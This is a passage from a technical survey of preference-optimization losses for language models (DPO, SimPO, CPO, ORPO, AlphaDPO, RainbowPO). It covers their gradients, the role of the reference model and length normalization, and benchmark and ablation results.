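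Averaging the log-probability over a response's tokens addresses two problems. First, total log-probability falls with length, so a loss based on totals has to raise the probability of long chosen responses a great deal before they outrank short rejected ones. DPO partly avoids this because the reference model's totals also fall with length. Second, when Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

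In SimPO, a larger target margin γ keeps a pair's gradient high until the chosen response leads by more. This does not restrain the policy, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, lists the margin as SimPO's form of regularization. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ reduced the average log-probability of chosen responses, and that the win rate first rose and then fell.

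*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference and γ as the gap between the two responses under that reference. This works only for γ = 0, because if every token is equally probable, both responses have the same average log-probability. Zhao and colleagues instead imagine a reference that favours the chosen response in every pair by the same amount per token. This gives the right formula, but such a reference would rank every pair in the data correctly, which no SFT model does.

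### One pair under four losses

Consider a short chosen response and a long rejected one.

| Log-probability | Chosen (20 tokens) | Rejected (50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, total | −30 | −60 |
| Reference, total | −34 | −58 |
| Log-ratio | +4 | −2 |
| Policy, per token | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The four losses disagree about which response the model currently prefers. For CPO and ORPO, the table considers only the preference term.

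| Loss | Value inside the sigmoid | Response ranked first | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.6 | Chosen | 0.35 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | 3.0 | Chosen | 0.05 |
| ORPO | −0.41 | Rejected | 0.60 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −0.6 − 1 = −1.6 | Rejected | 0.83 |

DPO gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one because its probability has risen relative to the reference model, while SimPO gives it a lower reward because its tokens are less probable on average. CPO's preference term produces almost no gradient for this pair, since the chosen response has a much higher total log-probability only because it is shorter.

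SimPO also pushes the two responses with different strengths. Its gradient with respect to the total log-probability has size 0.083 for the chosen response and 0.033 for the rejected one, because SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, which is 20 tokens for the chosen response and 50 for the rejected one. In DPO the size is 0.035 for both.

### Beta still multiplies the gradient

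The derivative of the SimPO loss with respect to the gap per token, as Kruzhilov writes it, is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SimPO}}}{\partial m}=-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta m).$$

SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, with β as a multiplier in front and again inside the sigmoid. When the chosen and rejected responses have the same average log-probability per token and the margin γ is 1, the gradient's weight is 0.73β, so halving β halves the gradient.

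As in DPO, the sigmoid can reverse the effect of β on the gradient's size for pairs with a large gap m. Setting the derivative of that size with respect to β to zero puts the turning point at $\beta m=1+e^{\gamma-\beta m}$, or βm ≈ 1.57 for γ = 1. At β = 2, a small decrease in β therefore enlarges the gradient only for pairs with a gap above 0.78 nats per token. As in DPO, Adam cancels most of the shared multiplier, but plain SGD does not.

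In SimPO, a pair's weight falls to one half when its gap reaches γ/β, which is 0.5 nats per token at γ = 1 and β = 2. Halving beta without changing γ doubles this gap to 1 nat per token, so a sweep over beta also changes how far the loss pushes the two responses in each pair apart.

In CPO, beta multiplies only the preference term. For new pairs with a small gap, lowering beta shifts the balance towards imitating the chosen responses. Adam does not undo this shift because it rescales the combined gradient, not each term separately.

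### SimPO's results against DPO

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on four starting models. The "Base" models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning before they were trained on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" models, Meng and colleagues had each model write new responses to the UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to choose the preference pairs. The table shows win rates in percent, with length-controlled rates for AlpacaEval 2.

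| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO scored 4 to 6 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases. CPO and ORPO, which also use no reference model, scored lower than DPO in all four, so the missing reference model alone can't explain SimPO's lead.

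Length normalization appears to matter more to SimPO than γ does. In an ablation on Mistral 7B Base, SimPO's score fell from 21.5% to 16.8% with γ = 0, and to 11.9% without length normalization, well below DPO's score. The model trained without normalization produced long, repetitive text. Fan and colleagues similarly write that simply dropping the reference model unbalances the chosen and rejected responses, and that SimPO needs length normalization to correct this.

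Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every method, a step many papers omit. But they tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). In the later comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best values of β for DPO on UltraFeedback were between 0.003 and 0.01, at or below the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. Some of SimPO's lead may therefore come from the narrower search for DPO.

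SimPO did not preserve other abilities better than DPO. On GSM8K, the Mistral Base model's score fell from 28.1% to 22.2% with SimPO and to 21.8% with DPO, but rose to 42.2% with ORPO. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's result to its supervised term.

The SimPO paper also reports that divergence from the SFT model, measured on held-out chosen responses, stayed fairly small under SimPO. A higher beta reduced it, though by less than in DPO. However, this measurement covers only responses from the dataset.

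### Removing only the reference

Liu and colleagues tested the reference-free loss without length normalization, a target margin or a supervised term. They also tested a loss whose reference was the probability the SFT model assigns to the response when it isn't given the prompt. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tuned beta separately for each loss. The table shows length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

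| Loss | Best β | Score | Held-out pairs the policy ranks correctly | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

DPO scored 3.4 points higher than the loss without a reference. The model trained with that loss ranked more pairs correctly, but its outputs were twice as long. The reference-free models gave more extreme probabilities to the end-of-response token, but those probabilities differed less between chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference stabilizes the model's behaviour.

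The best beta for the reference-free loss was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps to prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation is the sigmoid. At β = 100, a pair that the policy ranks correctly by only 0.05 nats has a weight below 1%. Training then acts on each pair almost only while the policy misranks it, which limits how far the policy moves.

They also compared their tuned DPO model with an ORPO model that had scored 14.7 on the public leaderboard. The ORPO model had beaten Zephyr, which used DPO at β = 0.1, but it lost to DPO at β = 0.01. ORPO's ranking above DPO had therefore depended on an untuned baseline, although the ORPO run was not part of the controlled experiment.

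Liu and colleagues did not test SimPO. With the SFT model as the reference, their best DPO score for Mistral was 16.25, close to the 15.1 that Meng and colleagues report for a similar model and well below SimPO's 21.5. Even with the stronger Mistral Instruct model as the reference, DPO reached 20.25. Their result is therefore evidence against removing the reference without a substitute, but it does not show that tuned DPO beats SimPO.

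### Which components matter

Zhao and colleagues added components from other methods to DPO one at a time. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to choose the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Added component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalization |
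|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Target margin | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Mixed reference | 40.2% | 47.5% |
| Scaling by the model's uncertainty | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| Selecting responses by reward before pairing | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| IPO's squared loss | 39.5% | – |
| Supervised term | – | 39.9% |

The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Length normalization helped even when the loss kept the reference model. The supervised term that CPO and ORPO rely on lowered the score by more than 4 points, and adding a target margin to DPO did not help.

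The mixed reference combines the SFT model with SimPO's margin. If $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ are the gaps per token under the policy and the SFT model, the value inside the sigmoid is

$$\beta\,m_\theta-\alpha\beta\,m_{\text{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma.$$

At α = 0 this is SimPO, and at α = 1 it is DPO with length normalization. Values in between worked best, which suggests that the SFT model's probabilities contain useful information but that DPO gives them too much weight. RainbowPO, Zhao and colleagues' final method, combines the mixed reference with length normalization and scaling by uncertainty.

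They then retuned DPO and SimPO for three passes through the data and compared them with RainbowPO.

| | DPO | SimPO | RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled | 43.7% | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4 as judge, raw | 43.9% | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B as judge, length-controlled | 60.1% | 60.9% | 63.9% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 2,284 | 1,843 | 1,878 |

SimPO led DPO by 4.7 points in GPT-4's length-controlled rating, but by less than 1 point in the raw rating and with the other judge. Its main advantage in this experiment was achieving about the same raw win rate with shorter answers. After a single training pass, SimPO had led by 10 points in the length-controlled rating. DPO gained more from further training, so the gap also depends on when training stops.

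Zhao and colleagues removed components from RainbowPO and found that length normalization mattered most. Removing it lowered the score by 6 points, while removing the mixed reference lowered it by 1 point. They tested one model on one benchmark and chose the settings by performance on that benchmark, so the exact ranking of components may differ for other models or benchmarks.

### Comparisons from 2026

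In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), Mistral 7B averaged 24.3% over six tests of knowledge and reasoning when trained with DPO, compared with 36.4% and 35.9% with the reference-free losses SimPO and CPO. The gap disappeared with the paper's correction, which aims to make rejected responses less likely without making chosen ones less likely. The averages were then 36.4% for DPO, 36.4% for SimPO and 36.3% for CPO.

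The first DPO run looks like a failed run rather than DPO's normal performance. It scored 22.7% on ARC, no better than guessing on a science test whose questions mostly have four options, though it still solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems. On a second model, where DPO did not collapse, uncorrected DPO averaged 44.8% and SimPO 45.5%. The choice between them made little difference on these tests, which do not measure the quality of open-ended answers.

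### Bringing part of the reference back

*AlphaPO* (2025) points out that adding a reference to SimPO replaces its fixed target with a separate target for each pair, $\gamma+\beta m_{\text{ref}}$. In the earlier example, the reference favours the rejected response, with a gap of −0.54 nats per token, so at β = 2 the target falls from 1 to −0.08 and the policy needs a smaller margin to reach it.

AlphaDPO also gives each pair its own target, but uses the reference differently:

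$$L_{\text{AlphaDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m_\theta-[\gamma+\alpha M^*]\big).$$

$M^*$ is βΔ, rescaled over the dataset to a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The program treats the term in square brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, a pair two standard deviations above the average margin has a target of 1.2, and a pair two standard deviations below has a target of 0.8.

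Wu and colleagues describe the method as a bridge between SimPO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1. The formula does not support the second half of this. Leaving aside the rescaling and length normalization, the value inside the sigmoid is

$$(1-\alpha)\beta\,\delta_\theta+\alpha\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}-\gamma,$$

while DPO has $\beta\delta_\theta-\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}$. The reference's gap enters with the opposite sign. AlphaDPO raises the target for pairs that the policy has already separated from the reference, so they keep more of their gradient. In this respect it resembles refreshing the reference more than it resembles DPO.

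Wu and colleagues report that the method scores higher than DPO and SimPO with models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with a best length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2. They also argue that it controls KL divergence, but they replace an average over many responses with the log-ratio of a single response, so their argument does not establish a limit on how far the policy moves.

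### Online training without a KL penalty

Training without a reference model is riskier when the model learns from its own new responses, because it can start producing text that no dataset contains. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, using the objective from which they derive SimPO. The derivation yields only the reference-free loss without length normalization or the target margin, which they describe as practical additions.

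They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The models generated summaries during training, and a separate reward model scored them. One group of runs had the usual KL penalty. In the other group, the reward for each response was

$$r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which adds a bonus for entropy. GPT-4o mini compared the final summaries with human-written ones.

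At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty worked well, but all three models overoptimized with the entropy bonus. Lower rates had mixed results:

- The 1B model improved stably at 10⁻⁷, but did about as well with no entropy bonus at all.
- The 2.8B model failed to beat its SFT model at 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸, for every strength of the bonus.
- The 6.9B model trained stably at 10⁻⁷.

Çağatan and Akgün tried six strengths of the entropy bonus and more than 40 configurations in total, so better tuning does not explain the baseline's win here. Limiting the size of each policy update also failed to fix the 2.8B model. However, they ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance.

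The formulas suggest why the entropy bonus fails to keep the policy close to the reference. Suppose the policy starts writing a strange 50-token response whose log-probability is −150 under the policy and −400 under the reference. The KL penalty subtracts 250β from the response's reward, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. The entropy bonus adds 3β because the response is still fairly improbable under the policy, and it rewards unlikely text whether or not the text makes sense.

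Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training rewarded low entropy, prevented overoptimization in the 1B model at 10⁻⁶ but did not produce stable improvement in the 2.8B model. The entropy bonus therefore contributes to the instability, but removing it does not substitute for a reference model.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these failures on fixed datasets because the data limit what it can learn from and γ replaces the reference's contribution to the margin. They support this by showing that the average reference gap per batch varied little while they trained Pythia 1B with DPO. But batch averages hide most of the variation between pairs. Yang and colleagues found that the gap had a standard deviation of 47 nats across individual pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaging over 64 pairs would reduce that to about 6 nats. A fixed γ can match the average gap but not the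 differences between pairs that a reference model supplies.
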